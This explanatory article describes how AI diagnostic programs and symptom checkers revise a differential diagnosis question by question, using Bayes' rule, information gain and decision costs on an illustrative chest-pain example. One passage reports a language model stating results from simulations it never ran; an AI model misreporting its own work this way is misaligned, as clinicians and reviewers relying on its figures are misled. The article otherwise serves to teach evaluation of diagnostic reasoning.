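# How AI diagnostic systems narrow a list of possible conditions by asking questions, and how to judge whether the narrowing is sound

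## What a differential diagnosis is and how a system questions a patient

A differential diagnosis is a ranked list of the conditions, or candidates, that could explain a patient's complaint. Doctors draw up this list early in a consultation, then add, remove or reorder candidates as they learn more. Researchers have written computer programs for diagnosis since the 1960s, and many programs now also interview the patient. A symptom-checker app, or a chatbot that runs on a language model (an AI system trained to predict text), asks a question, revises its list based on the answer, and asks another. Whether the answers justified each revision is a separate matter from whether the final diagnosis is correct, and it is harder to judge from outside.

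### Why doctors keep a list

A complaint seldom points to one condition. The US National Academies report *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015) notes that thousands of diseases share a limited number of symptoms. It describes a clinician who settles on acid reflux because reflux is common, when the patient is having a heart attack. The report classes this as base-rate neglect, the habit of ignoring how common a disease is. That label seems wrong, since the clinician relied too heavily on the base rate. Reflux may well belong at the top of the list, but the clinician should have kept other conditions below it.

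A less likely condition may be the one that kills the patient. According to *Towards Trustworthy Automatic Diagnosis Systems by Emulating Doctors' Reasoning* (Fansi Tchango, Goel and colleagues, 2022), doctors ask about severe conditions as soon as these become plausible, even when a milder one is more likely. Conversation alone often cannot identify a single disease, so several candidates usually remain after the interview, and the doctor orders tests to distinguish them.

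Doctors also use the list to choose their questions. *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research* traces this idea to the 1970s, when researchers watched physicians and students think aloud as they interviewed standardized patients (people who act out a case). Both groups formed one or a few hypotheses early and then looked for information to confirm or refute them. Experts followed the same procedure as students but did better because their hypotheses were better. A program can likewise follow the procedure faultlessly and still miss the diagnosis if the right condition never makes the list.

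Suppose a patient has had severe pain low in the chest for an hour. The first list of possible conditions is reflux 50%, acute coronary syndrome (a sudden shortage of blood to the heart muscle, including heart attacks) 30%, pulmonary embolism (a clot in the arteries of the lung) 10%, and pancreatitis (inflammation of the pancreas) 10%. Three questions could help tell these conditions apart. The table gives the chance that a patient with each condition would answer yes to each question. The figures in both the list and the table are made up for the arithmetic and have no clinical standing.

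| Question | Reflux | Acute coronary syndrome | Pulmonary embolism | Pancreatitis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Does the pain go through to the back? | 10% | 10% | 5% | 60% |
| B. Is it worse on a deep breath? | 5% | 10% | 70% | 20% |
| C. Does it come on with exertion? | 10% | 50% | 20% | 5% |

### The loop, turn by turn

The interview proceeds in turns, each made up of a question, the patient's answer and a revision of the list of possible conditions. *MeDxAgent* (Sanghvi, Akash and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the simplest versions, a basic system that the paper then improves. The program opens with "What brings you in today?" and the patient names the main complaint. In each later turn, it asks a question and, after the answer, lists three candidate conditions, each with a short reason and a confidence score. The interview ends if a candidate reaches 95%. If none has after 20 turns,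 the program chooses the candidate that scored highest in the last turn.

The chest-pain patient's opening complaint is the hour of pain, and the four candidates are the first list. The program might then ask question A. If the patient answers yes, pancreatitis should move up the list. If it stays at the bottom, a reviewer should ask why.

Commercial engines follow the same loop but keep track of more information. Infermedica's *Diagnosis* page documents an engine that other companies build into their own symptom checkers. At every turn, the app sends the patient's age, sex and all the answers so far. The engine returns the next question, a ranked list of conditions with probabilities and, in most set-ups, a flag that recommends stopping or continuing. In the documentation's sample response, otitis externa (inflammation of the ear canal) ranks first with a probability of about 17%, followed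 by earwax blockage at 11% and a viral throat infection at 6%. The next question is whether the pain increases when the patient presses around the ear. The flag recommends continuing, which fits a leading probability still far too low for a diagnosis.

A patient can answer yes, no or don't know. The documentation warns developers not to swap the last two, because their mathematical meanings differ. A "no" is evidence against every condition that usually produces the symptom, while a "don't know" provides little evidence and should leave the list roughly unchanged.

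New findings can lengthen the list of possible conditions as well as shorten it. *Information theory and diagnostic reasoning in primary care* (Willis, 2026) treats the differential as a set of probabilities that changes with each finding, and gives the example of a feverish child with what looks like a viral rash. If the doctor then notices mottled skin and slow blood return in the legs, serious bacterial infection becomes more likely, and the doctor may have to add conditions that were not on the list.

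After each revision, the clinician or system either asks another question or stops. Once one or two candidates remain, the National Academies committee expects clinicians to check whether the leading diagnosis accounts for all the signs and symptoms, and whether a single diagnosis is enough. Clinicians need to reduce uncertainty only far enough to make a good decision about care, and that threshold depends on the harm that treatment, delay or further testing could do. The two systems above use cruder stopping rules. Sanghvi and colleagues' basic system and Infermedica's flag both rely on confidence and the number of turns. Infermedica's engine also marks answers that suggest an emergency, and an app may end the interview early for that reason.

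### Where the list lives

The oldest programs store medical knowledge in an explicit table, like the small one above but much larger. DXplain, which Massachusetts General Hospital developed in the 1980s and still runs, holds more than 2,680 disease profiles and 6,100 findings, according to Feldman, Hoffer and colleagues (2025), in *Dedicated AI Expert System vs Generative AI With Large Language Model*. A clinician enters the findings, so DXplain ranks conditions without interviewing anyone. Many symptom-checker apps also interview the user. *Patients’ Utilization and Perception of an Artificial Intelligence–Based Symptom Assessment* (Miller, Gilbert and colleagues, 2020) describes one such app, Ada, whose disease models are compiled by doctors from the medical literature. Ada uses these models as a Bayesian network, a web of probabilities linking diseases to findings, and calculates which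 question to ask next from all the earlier answers.

An explicit table lets people trace a mistake to an entry and correct it. In one of Feldman and colleagues' test cases, a patient with three weeks of chest pain had an aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery, but DXplain did not list it among its first 25 candidates. The researchers found the cause in the table, which counted a long history of pain too heavily against that disease.

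Other programs learn to pick questions through training instead of using a hand-built table. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives a numerical reward for good ones. Most early systems were trained to find the one true disease, which Fansi Tchango and colleagues thought a poor fit for how doctors work. Their own program, CASANDE, has two parts. One picks the next question from a fixed menu or ends the interview; the other predicts the whole differential after every answer. Early in an interview, the training rewards questions that change the list a good deal. Later, it favours questions that bring the list closer to a reference list, and there is a separate reward for ruling out severe conditions that do not belong. *DDXPlus* (2022) provides a large collection of synthetic patients for training such programs on full differentials. A reviewer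 with access to CASANDE's output could read its list turn by turn, but could not look up why a condition moved, because the program's knowledge is stored in the weights of a neural network.

Language models write both the questions and the list of possible conditions as ordinary text. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes MAI-DxO, a Microsoft system in which a single language model plays a panel of five doctors. One of them, "Dr. Hypothesis", keeps a ranked list of the three most likely conditions and updates their probabilities after each finding, while "Dr. Challenger" looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis. The probabilities come from the same model that plays the other four doctors.

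A written list of this sort is easy to misread as an explanation of the program's questions. In Sanghvi and colleagues' basic system, one component writes the next question and another writes the three candidates, both from the conversation so far. The questioner never receives the list, so the list cannot explain why the program asked what it asked. The component that writes the list does not receive its own previous version either. The researchers also tried feeding the candidates back to the questioner, and whether this helped depended heavily on when they began. Feldman and colleagues note that language models can give different responses to the same input, so a candidate may move between two turns for no clinical reason.

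DiagAgent has features of the last two designs. In *Evolving Interactive Diagnostic Agents in a Virtual Clinical Environment*, Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a language model to choose the next examination or commit to a diagnosis, with rewards for the right diagnosis, relevant examinations and fewer turns. It ends with a single diagnosis and keeps no running list, so a reviewer can see which examinations it ordered but has to guess which conditions were under consideration.

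Even where a list exists, it may reach the reviewer late or incomplete. Infermedica's engine returns a list after every answer, but the list contains only one condition until at least three findings are recorded. Infermedica's *FAQ* confirms that this is a security measure to keep others from copying its model. Someone looking at the first turn of such an interview could easily conclude that the engine had already ruled out every alternative. Ada gives its user a list only after the questions end. *Patient's Perception of Digital Symptom Assessment Technologies in Rheumatology* describes Ada's report, which lists the symptoms present, absent and unsure, and up to five diseases with their probabilities.

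In *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*, Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025) studied AMIE, Google's conversational system, which likewise gave its list of possible conditions in a questionnaire after each consultation. To reconstruct its earlier lists, they cut the transcripts off at various lengths and had AMIE write a differential from each fragment. The same method should work on any system that accepts a transcript, though the reconstructed lists may differ from whatever guided the original questions.

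### Simulated patients and accuracy scores

Researchers rarely begin by testing these interviews on sick people. The AMIE study used trained actors, who played 159 scenarios by text chat. More often, a program simulates the patient. It holds a case file and reveals a finding only when asked for it, so a system that doesn't ask about the patient's back will miss any findings there.

Designers disagree about what a simulated patient should do when asked something the case file doesn't cover. In Sanghvi and colleagues' set-up, it answers "I don't know". Nori and colleagues had tried a similar reply, "Not Available", and found that it revealed which lines of inquiry the original case had not followed and discouraged the questioner from pursuing reasonable alternatives. Their simulated patient, the Gatekeeper, therefore invents a realistic result consistent with the rest of the case. The Gatekeeper's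 file includes the true diagnosis, and Sanghvi and colleagues object that inventing results this way can leak the answer and inflate accuracy. However, physicians who reviewed 508 of the Gatekeeper's replies flagged eight as possible problems and eventually agreed that none had leaked the diagnosis.

The objection is fair in principle, but the remedy creates problems of its own. Sanghvi and colleagues concede that real patients rarely say "I don't know" repeatedly. In the record, a good question that gets this answer also looks the same as a useless one. Anyone judging such an interview has to check whether the file contained an answer before blaming the program for a list that did not change.

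Researchers usually score the final list by top-1 accuracy, the share of cases in which the right diagnosis is ranked first, or top-3 accuracy, the share in which it is among the first three. If the chest-pain patient has acute coronary syndrome, the starting list is wrong by the first measure and right by the second. Both scores depend on what counts as a match. Sanghvi and colleagues count an answer as correct if it is more specific than the reference and wrong if it is more general, so "pancreatitis" would fail if the file said "gallstone pancreatitis". Nori and colleagues grade on a five-point scale and accept a missing detail that would leave treatment largely unchanged, so the same answer might pass. Tu and colleagues used the majority vote of three specialists.

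### Sound narrowing

A system can score high on either measure and still question patients badly. Suppose the chest-pain patient says the pain goes through to the back, but the program leaves its list unchanged and stops with reflux on top. If the patient does have reflux, the case counts as a success under top-1 accuracy, even though the next patient with the same answers may have pancreatitis.

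Narrowing the list is sound when the patient's answers justify every change in a condition's ranking, and the system stops asking questions only when it has enough evidence for the decision. The amount needed depends on the decision, since sending someone to an emergency department takes much less evidence than naming the disease.

Narrowing can go wrong when a program moves a candidate up or down the list further than an answer warrants, or in the wrong direction. In premature narrowing, the program drops a candidate, or stops testing it, before the answers have made it unlikely. In premature stopping, which clinicians call premature closure, it commits to a diagnosis before it has enough evidence. An ignored answer is one that should have changed the list but did not. A stuck list stays the same over several turns despite informative answers.

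## How an answer should change the ranking

Bayes' rule gives a reviewer some idea of how far an answer should have moved the list. It starts from the probability of a condition before the patient replied (the prior) and gives the probability afterwards (the posterior). Doctors already use it for laboratory tests. Obradović and Ziegler (2026) describe the standard procedure in *Knowing Less After a Diagnostic Test*. The clinician estimates how likely the illness is, sees the result, and revises the estimate using the test's error rates, usually with an online calculator or a printed chart. The same arithmetic works for a patient's answer to a question.

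### Bayes' rule on the chest-pain list

Under the rule, a condition rises if it made the answer more likely than the list as a whole did, and falls if it made the answer less likely. As a formula:

P(condition | answer) = P(answer | condition) × P(condition) ÷ P(answer)

The bar means "given". The first term on the right, the likelihood, is the chance that a patient with the condition would answer this way. P(answer) is the chance of that answer across the whole list, and dividing by it makes the updated probabilities add up to 100%.

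Suppose the patient with an hour of chest pain answers yes to question A, meaning the pain goes through to the back. The update below uses the same made-up figures as before.

| Condition | Before | Chance of a yes | Before × chance | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflux | 50% | 10% | 5.0% | 34.5% |
| Acute coronary syndrome | 30% | 10% | 3.0% | 20.7% |
| Pulmonary embolism | 10% | 5% | 0.5% | 3.4% |
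| Pancreatitis | 10% | 60% | 6.0% | 41.4% |
| Total | 100% | | 14.5% | 100% |

Pancreatitis climbs from 10% to 41% and passes reflux, which drops to 34%.

Clinicians often do the same calculation with odds, because it takes a single multiplication: posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio. The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the answer is in patients with the condition than in patients without it. Pancreatitis starts at odds of 1 to 9. The chance of a yes is 60% in patients with pancreatitis and about 9.4% in patients without it (the average over the other three conditions, weighted by their probabilities), so the ratio is about 6.4. Multiplying gives odds of roughly 0.7 to 1, or a probability of 41%, as before.

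For a test with two results, the likelihood ratio of a positive result is the sensitivity (the share of people with the disease who test positive) divided by one minus the specificity (the share of people without it who test negative). According to *Balancing Evidentiary Value and Sample Size of Adaptive Designs* (2025), this ratio does not depend on how likely the disease was beforehand. That is true when one disease is compared with its absence. On a list of several conditions, the false positive rate for one disease is an average over the other conditions, weighted by how likely each is, so the ratio changes as their probabilities change.

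A comparison between two named conditions is steadier and easier to check. A yes to question A is six times as likely with pancreatitis as with reflux, so the odds of pancreatitis against reflux rise from 1:5 to 6:5. A yes is equally likely with reflux and with acute coronary syndrome, so those two should both fall but keep their ratio of 5:3. If a program's list shows reflux falling and acute coronary syndrome rising after this answer, something other than the answer changed their ratio.

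The list is no shorter than before, and the probabilities are slightly more spread out. Entropy measures this spread, from zero bits when one candidate is certain to two bits when four are equally likely. Here it rises from 1.685 to 1.694 because the answer took probability away from a clear leader and left two conditions close together at the top. A question cannot raise the entropy on average over its two possible answers, but a particular answer can. A sound update therefore need not shorten the list, and a reviewer who looks only for shrinking lists would wrongly mark this one as a failure.

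### One answer counted twice

The posterior after one answer becomes the prior for the next. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, write this as a product, with one likelihood for each answer so far. The product is correct only if the answers are independent within each condition. Among patients who all have pancreatitis, for example, knowing one answer must not help predict the next.

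Rephrased questions break that assumption. Suppose the program follows question A with "Do you feel it in your back as well?" and the patient says yes again. If the program multiplies by the same column again, pancreatitis jumps from 41% to 81% and reflux falls to 11%, even though the second yes adds almost no information. The program should instead multiply by the chance of a second yes among patients who have already said yes once. That chance is close to 100% for every condition on the list, so pancreatitis should stay at about 41%.

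*Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) retells Wittgenstein's example of a man who doubts a newspaper story and buys another copy of the same paper to check it. A different newspaper that relied on the same wire report would be slightly better evidence than the second copy, but weaker than an independent report. Many pairs of symptoms, such as nausea and vomiting, are probably like two newspapers with the same source, so the second symptom should change the ranking less than it would if the two were independent.

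*Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) calculates how much more. It uses puzzles with a hidden yes-or-no fact and two sources, each of which sends three reports that are right 65% of the time. Three agreeing reports from one source count as three independent reports if their errors are unrelated, as one if they are copies, and as 1.70 or 1.27 at two intermediate levels of dependence. At the 1.27 level, the second report adds about a quarter as much evidence as an independent one. Giving the patient's second yes that weight would put pancreatitis at 53%, though the weight comes from a much tidier setting than a medical interview.

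The researchers then gave the puzzles, with the rules stated, to four commercial language models. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol weighted the reports almost exactly right. Claude Haiku 5.5 treated three copies as worth 2.9 reports, while GPT-6 Luna stayed too close to the starting probability. Telling the models to count each source once helped Haiku when the reports were copies, but it hurt Haiku, Opus and Sol when the reports were independent. Opus and Sol had weighted the independent reports correctly without that instruction. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) addresses the same fault in language models that check medical claims and give too much credit to several publications from one trial.

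### Unsure and contradictory patients

Under the formula, "I don't know" should barely change the list. If patients with each of the four conditions are equally likely to be unsure, every row of the table shrinks by the same factor. A program that records the reply as a no would cut pancreatitis from 10% to 5% without any evidence against it.

Simulated interviews can build in this mistake by treating missing information as a no. In *ProbMedTOD*, Saley, Gurnani and colleagues (2026) tested a system that keeps its probabilities in a Bayesian network. Their standard simulated patient answers no whenever the case file lacks the answer. Accuracy fell overall when they used a noisier patient that sometimes guesses or is unsure. Language models can also react to uninformative answers. In *From Evidence to Belief* (2025), irrelevant evidence lowered the models' confidence, though Bayes' rule calls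 for no change.

Contradictory answers are harder to handle. If the patient says yes to question A and then no to the reworded version, multiplying both answers in as if they were independent leaves pancreatitis at 24%, more than double its starting figure, because with these numbers a yes is stronger evidence for pancreatitis than a no is against it. That result is hard to defend. The pain either goes through to the back or it doesn't, so the patient probably misunderstood one of the questions (or the pain has changed), and the program should ask which. In Shao and colleagues' puzzles, where a yes and a no carry equal weight, two reports one way and one the other from the same source count as exactly one report for the majority side. That suits a source whose errors are random, but a patient who misheard a question can correct the answer.

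Some patients consistently exaggerate or play down what they feel. The rule can allow for this, since the likelihood is the chance of this patient giving this answer. "Worst pain ever" should count for less from someone who describes every pain that way. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tested this with simulated triage patients, some anxious and some dismissive of their symptoms. The model had to infer each patient's communication style as well as the urgency of the case. Larger models were better at recognising the style, but they were much less reliable at using it and tended to push cases of middling urgency towards the extremes.

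### What the list leaves out

Bayes' rule divides probability only among the conditions on the list. Aortic dissection, which can also cause pain that spreads through to the back, is missing from the chest-pain list. Suppose it had been there at 2%, with a 70% chance of a yes to question A (both figures are made up, like the rest). The yes would have raised it to 9%, too high for a doctor to ignore, and pancreatitis would have reached 38% instead of 41%. Because dissection is not on the list, the patient may be in danger even though the arithmetic is correct.

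The 14.5% at the foot of the table is the probability, based on the listed conditions, that the patient would give this answer. One unlikely answer means little, but if the patient keeps giving answers that are unlikely under every listed condition, the right condition may be missing from the list. Users can't see this warning sign in programs that show only the rescaled percentages.

Saley and colleagues measured the effect of leaving the right condition off the list. They scored each final list by reciprocal rank, which gives 1 for the right diagnosis in first place, a half for second, a third for third, and so on. On the synthetic DDXPlus patients, their network's final list included the right diagnosis in 71% of the cases run with Qwen3 4B, a small language model. The network raised the model's average score by 0.21 in those cases and lowered it by 0.17 in the rest. For the much stronger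 Gemini 3.8 Flash, the gain was only 0.05 and the loss was 0.23, so a list without the right diagnosis lowered the stronger model's score more.

A patient with two conditions causes a different problem. The percentages on the chest-pain list add up to 100% because the rule assumes that exactly one candidate is responsible, so evidence for pancreatitis counts against reflux. But someone with years of reflux can also develop pancreatitis. ProbMedTOD's network could in principle represent both. Its formula for combined causes would put the chance of a yes to question A at 64% in a patient with both conditions, compared with 60% for pancreatitis alone. For speed, though, the system assumes one active disease at a time, since 49 diseases already make 1,176 possible pairs.

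Saley and colleagues checked whether this hurt patients with a second illness, and found that the network improved small models by about as much for those patients as for patients without one. But they scored only the principal diagnosis, so a system that found the pancreatitis and dropped the reflux would have been scored as correct.

### Where the figures come from

The same yes can lead to quite different lists, depending on the starting probabilities. In a general practice, the list might start with reflux at 80%, acute coronary syndrome at 10%, and the other two conditions at 5% each. A yes to question A would then raise pancreatitis to 24% and leave reflux first at 65%. If all four conditions had started equal, the same answer would raise pancreatitis to 71%. These figures are also invented. MedClarify, a system described below, starts its candidates with equal probabilities.

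Starting probabilities can also come from the wrong population. The network in ProbMedTOD uses estimates for the general public, including healthy people, whereas a comparison network built from DDXPlus cases uses only people who are already ill, so the researchers could not compare the two sets directly. A language model's word probabilities can't replace these estimates either, a point made in the title of *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models: next-word probability is not pre-test probability*.

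The likelihoods are uncertain too. If the chance that a patient with pancreatitis answers yes were anywhere between 40% and 80%, the probability of pancreatitis after a yes would lie between 32% and 48%. At the lower end, reflux would still rank first at 40%, so even the order of the list is uncertain. Obradović and Ziegler show that a test can also leave a diagnosis less certain than before. This happens when its plausible error rates include a combination at which it is no better than chance, because the range of probabilities after either result then contains the starting probability. They call this kind of test dilation-inducing, and found that the data behind an influential study of chest CT scans for COVID-19 were consistent with CT being such a test.

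### Carrying probabilities forward or writing a new list

After each reply in ProbMedTOD, a language model identifies which symptoms and risk factors the patient has confirmed or denied and adds them to a running record. The network then computes the list of possible conditions from that record. A reviewer with the record and the network's probabilities can redo the calculation for any turn and see which finding moved a condition up or down the list.

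A language model that writes a fresh list each turn, as in Sanghvi and colleagues' basic system, leaves no such trail, because nothing ties its new percentages to the previous ones. It may also disregard its initial estimate. In one test in *AutoDiscovery* (2025), researchers gave a model with a strong prior 25 supporting and 25 contradicting facts. The model's stated probability fell to 0.51, as if it had no prior. Combining the prior and the evidence by Bayes' rule gave 0.74.

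When a list has no numbers, a reviewer can still judge whether an answer changes the ranking in the right direction and by roughly the right amount. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) does this on a five-point scale. A response scores 1 if it ignores important new evidence or revises the wrong way, and 2 if it reacts far too strongly or too weakly. The rubric also covers base rates and double counting.

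Carrying probabilities forward does not always improve the list. On DDXPlus patients, the network raised Qwen3 4B's average reciprocal rank from 0.45 to 0.55, but Gemini 3.8 Flash's fell from 0.78 to 0.76. The network alone scored 0.53. Saley and colleagues suggest that large models already do much of this reasoning implicitly, which fits these results, but implicit reasoning is little help to someone who has to check it.

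Gaps in the network can cause large errors. If the network does not link a symptom to a disease, ProbMedTOD assumes that a patient with the disease has a one-in-a-thousand chance of having the symptom. If the chest-pain table lacked an entry connecting reflux with pain in the back, a yes to question A would cut the probability of reflux from 50% to about half a percent, as a near-conclusive test would. This may be why Qwen3 4B's score rose from 0.54 to 0.67 when the researchers replaced the automatically built links with ones derived from a million DDXPlus cases.

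The raw probabilities were also overconfident. One likely cause is the double counting described above, since the formula treats related symptoms as independent.

*BALAR* (2026) describes a compromise in which a language model estimates the probabilities and ordinary arithmetic combines them. In its worked headache case, the model estimates that a patient with a vascular cause has a 72% chance of answering "yes, definitely" to the first question, against 8% for other causes. The patient replies in free text, so the model divides probability among the fixed answer options, with 91% on the best match. The update raises the probability of the leading explanation from 19% to 59%. Dividing the reply among the options is a sensible way to handle vague answers, because a half-hearted yes then shifts the probabilities less than a firm one.

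### MedClarify's update step

In *MedClarify* (Wong, Heesen and colleagues, 2026), a language model proposes five candidate conditions with confidence scores, the program picks a question, and a Bayesian step revises the scores after the reply. The posterior for each condition is proportional to its prior times the likelihood of the new evidence given that condition. The program also adds the answer to the written case, so the model reads it at the next turn.

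Wong and colleagues argue that adding each answer to the case isn't enough, because the model generates its confidence scores independently at every turn and tends to focus on the same few striking details. Rankings can then jump about between turns, and evidence from earlier answers may never accumulate. The Bayesian step starts each new ranking from the previous one.

Sometimes the model proposes a condition that was not on the previous list. A prior of zero would stay at zero whatever the answer, so MedClarify gives the new condition the average prior of the existing candidates. This is high for a rare condition. Adding aortic dissection to the four chest-pain conditions would give it 25%, or 20% once all five add up to 100%, ahead of pancreatitis at 8%. With the same made-up 70% chance of a yes, a yes to question A would then raise dissection to 55%, compared with 9% when its prior was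 2%. When a rare condition enters the list near the top, a reviewer should check whether the answer or the default prior put it there.

The last part of the step is smoothing, or temperature scaling. The program divides the logarithm of each probability by 1.1 and rescales, which makes the probabilities slightly more even so that the interview does not end too soon. On the chest-pain list, pancreatitis would go from 41% to 40% and pulmonary embolism from 3.4% to 4.2%. One round has little effect, but if each smoothed list becomes the next prior, as the description implies, the effect compounds. After ten turns, the first answer keeps only about 39% of its original weight on the logarithmic scale, although Bayes' rule gives no reason to discount earlier answers.

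A larger doubt is how the program obtains the likelihood, which the formula defines as the probability of the new evidence under each candidate. The method's description doesn't specify this, but the paper's overview shows the model's new confidence scores going into the update. The model gives those scores after reading the whole case, including earlier answers, so if they stand in for the likelihood, each old answer counts again at every turn. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a program that guards against a related error by removing the running probability from the evidence summary before asking a model how strong a new piece of evidence is. Wong and colleagues also hold that the scores need only rank the candidates sensibly. That is enough for a ranking, but a rule that multiplies the scores also depends on their size.

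MedClarify narrowed its lists of possible conditions faster than a simpler system that also asked questions, and its diagnoses were more often right. This comparison doesn't show that the update step caused the improvement, because the two systems also chose their questions differently. Testing MedClarify without Bayesian updating doesn't show this either, because that version also used a simpler formula for choosing questions.

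### Whether language models follow the rule

Tests from 2025 and 2026 give mixed results, and much depends on whether the model works through the problem before it answers. In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran and colleagues (2025) found that among models with only basic text training, the larger and more capable ones followed the theorem more closely. Samanta and colleagues showed seven open models a sequence of coin flips and asked them to predict the next one. The models usually adjusted their predictions in the right direction but by the wrong amount. The small ones stayed too close to even odds, and the larger ones often moved too quickly towards certainty. The test used older models and measured only their immediate answers.

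Filbry and colleagues compared newer models with and without reasoning, which means working through the steps before replying. In one test, which resembles the chest-pain table, the model receives eight invented classes of protein, a starting probability for each, and enough information to work out how likely each class is to produce each experimental result. It must state new probabilities after every result. All the models strayed far from the correct figures within a few results when they didn't use reasoning, but the newer ones were almost exact through all six experiments when they did.

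In a harder version, where the calculation had no simple solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported results from simulations it had not run. When it could run code, it came close to the correct figures. A precise-looking percentage on a diagnostic list may therefore not come from any calculation.

A patient interview is harder in one respect, because the model has no table of probabilities and must estimate from its own knowledge how likely a patient with pancreatitis is to answer yes. *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke and colleagues, 2026) examined whether models' probabilities fit together and found that they did not always do so. Filbry and colleagues ran a similar check with an animal guessing game, using the model's own judgement of how well each animal fit each answer. With reasoning, the best model's lists mostly agreed with its own judgements for up to ten answers, about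 the length of a MedClarify interview. But a model can be consistent and still be wrong about how often pancreatitis causes back pain.

How a program collects the probabilities also matters. When Filbry and colleagues asked for related probabilities in separate chats, the answers broke basic rules, such as exclusive outcomes adding up to 100%, in more than half of the scenarios for almost every model and rule they tested. When they asked within a single conversation, violations fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4, a smaller open model. BALAR fills in its likelihood tables through parallel calls to the model, and MedClarify asks for new confidence scores at every turn, so both may be collecting their numbers in the less coherent way.

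## How the next question is chosen

Careful updating with Bayes' rule can't make up for asking the wrong questions, because a program can only use the answers it collects. Some programs let a language model choose each question, while others calculate how much each possible question is likely to help. Reviewers can also use this calculation to judge programs that don't perform it, by comparing the questions those programs ask with the ones the calculation ranks highest.

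### Expected information gain

The usual calculation starts from entropy, the measure of how spread out the list is. In bits, the formula is:

H = −Σ p × log₂(p)

Here p is the probability of one candidate, and the sum includes every candidate on the list. On the chest-pain list, reflux contributes 0.500 bits, acute coronary syndrome 0.521, and pulmonary embolism and pancreatitis 0.332 each, for a total of 1.685. A yes-or-no question can remove at most one bit on average, so no single question could always narrow this list to one condition.

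The program doesn't know in advance which answer it will get. It therefore works out the entropy after a yes and after a no, weights each by the chance of that answer, and subtracts the total from the present entropy:

Gain = H(now) − [P(yes) × H(after yes) + P(no) × H(after no)]

The result is the expected information gain, which is how much the question will reduce entropy on average. The table shows this for the three chest-pain questions, using the same made-up figures as before.

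| Question | Chance of a yes | Entropy after a yes | Entropy after a no | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Through to the back? | 14.5% | 1.694 | 1.571 | 0.096 |
| B. Worse on a deep breath? | 14.5% | 1.809 | 1.486 | 0.153 |
| C. Comes on with exertion? | 22.5% | 1.305 | 1.623 | 0.134 |

For question B, the sum is 1.6855 − (0.145 × 1.8089 + 0.855 × 1.4856) = 0.153 bits, so the program should ask B first. B comes out ahead because most patients with this list of possible conditions would answer no, and a no cuts the probability of pulmonary embolism from 10% to 3.5% and leaves reflux at 56%. A yes is unlikely, and would make the list more spread out than it is now, with pulmonary embolism at 48% and the other three conditions between 14% and 21%.

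Question A does worst because it can't separate reflux from acute coronary syndrome, which together account for 80% of the probability. Patients with either condition are equally likely to say yes. A reviewer can check this without arithmetic by asking whether patients with the leading conditions would answer the question differently.

The expected gains change after every answer. If the patient says no to B, C is the better next question, with an expected gain of 0.141 bits against 0.088 for A. If the patient says yes to B, A is better, with 0.147 bits against 0.092 for C. These figures assume that the answers are independent within each condition. A fixed questionnaire can't adjust in this way, so a program that asks the same questions in the same order whatever the patient says probably isn't using the list of possible conditions to choose them.

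### Information that changes no decision

Entropy doesn't depend on what the conditions are. The chest-pain list would have the same entropy if its four candidates were kinds of indigestion with the same probabilities. A question can therefore provide a lot of information without changing what happens to the patient.

Suppose a clinic sends anyone with more than a 2% chance of acute coronary syndrome to emergency care (the 2% is also made up). This patient starts at 30%. A yes to question A or B would lower that to 21%, and a no to question C would lower it to 19%. The other answers would raise it. Even the most reassuring combination of all three answers leaves the probability at about 8%, so the advice is to go to emergency care whatever the patient says. For this decision, it is best to ask no more questions, since each one delays the patient.

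Decision theory quantifies this by assigning each mistake a loss, a number for how bad it is. A 2% threshold implies a judgement that keeping a patient with acute coronary syndrome at home is 49 times as bad as sending in a patient without it, because the two expected losses are equal at 2% (0.02 × 49 = 0.98 × 1). The value of a question is the expected loss of the best action now, minus the average expected loss of the best action after the answer. For this patient, the expected loss is 0.7 for sending in and 14.7 for keeping at home. Sending in remains the better action after every possible answer, so the average loss stays at 0.7 and all three questions have a value of zero, even before counting the time they take.

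A question's value also depends on the starting list. If acute coronary syndrome had started at 3%, with the other conditions in their original proportions, a no to question C would have lowered it to 1.7%, which could have changed the advice about the heart. The other dangerous conditions would need their own thresholds. The answers may also matter for later decisions. For instance, a yes to question A gives emergency doctors a reason to test early for pancreatitis.

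Programs that choose tests this way date back nearly sixty years. Gorry (1967), in *Problem-Solving Strategies in a System for Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, described one that he built at MIT. The user entered how common each disease was, how often each disease produced each finding, the loss from running each test, and the loss from mistaking any disease for any other. The loss from a test could include money, skilled people's time, and discomfort or danger to the patient. At each step, the program compared the expected loss of making a diagnosis immediately with the expected loss of running each available test first. It chose the option with the smallest expected loss, so the same comparison determined both what to test and when to stop.

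Ideally, such a program would consider every possible sequence of tests, since a test may be useful only in combination with a second one. Gorry showed that this was impractical, because with ten tests to choose from, there are about 30,000 ways to pick and order five. His program let the user limit how many tests ahead it looked and how many it considered at each step, but with these limits it sometimes missed the best plan. The formula for expected information gain above looks only one question ahead, so it can also miss the best plan.

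Gorry tried the program on twelve real cases of bone tumour, with nine types of tumour and 32 possible tests. He gave every test a cost of 1 and every misdiagnosis a cost of 100,000, and called the figures arbitrary. At that ratio, a test is worth running if it lowers the chance of a wrong diagnosis by as little as one in 100,000. He concluded from a wider set of trials that choosing them one at a time could still greatly reduce the number of tests performed.

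Gorry then presented the work to medical readers with the physician Octo Barnett. Their 1968 paper *Sequential Diagnosis by Computer* described a program that weighs the risk of diagnosing now against the cost of more tests and the value of the evidence they could provide. Their second paper that year, *Experience with a Model of Sequential Diagnosis*, applied the approach to congenital heart disease.

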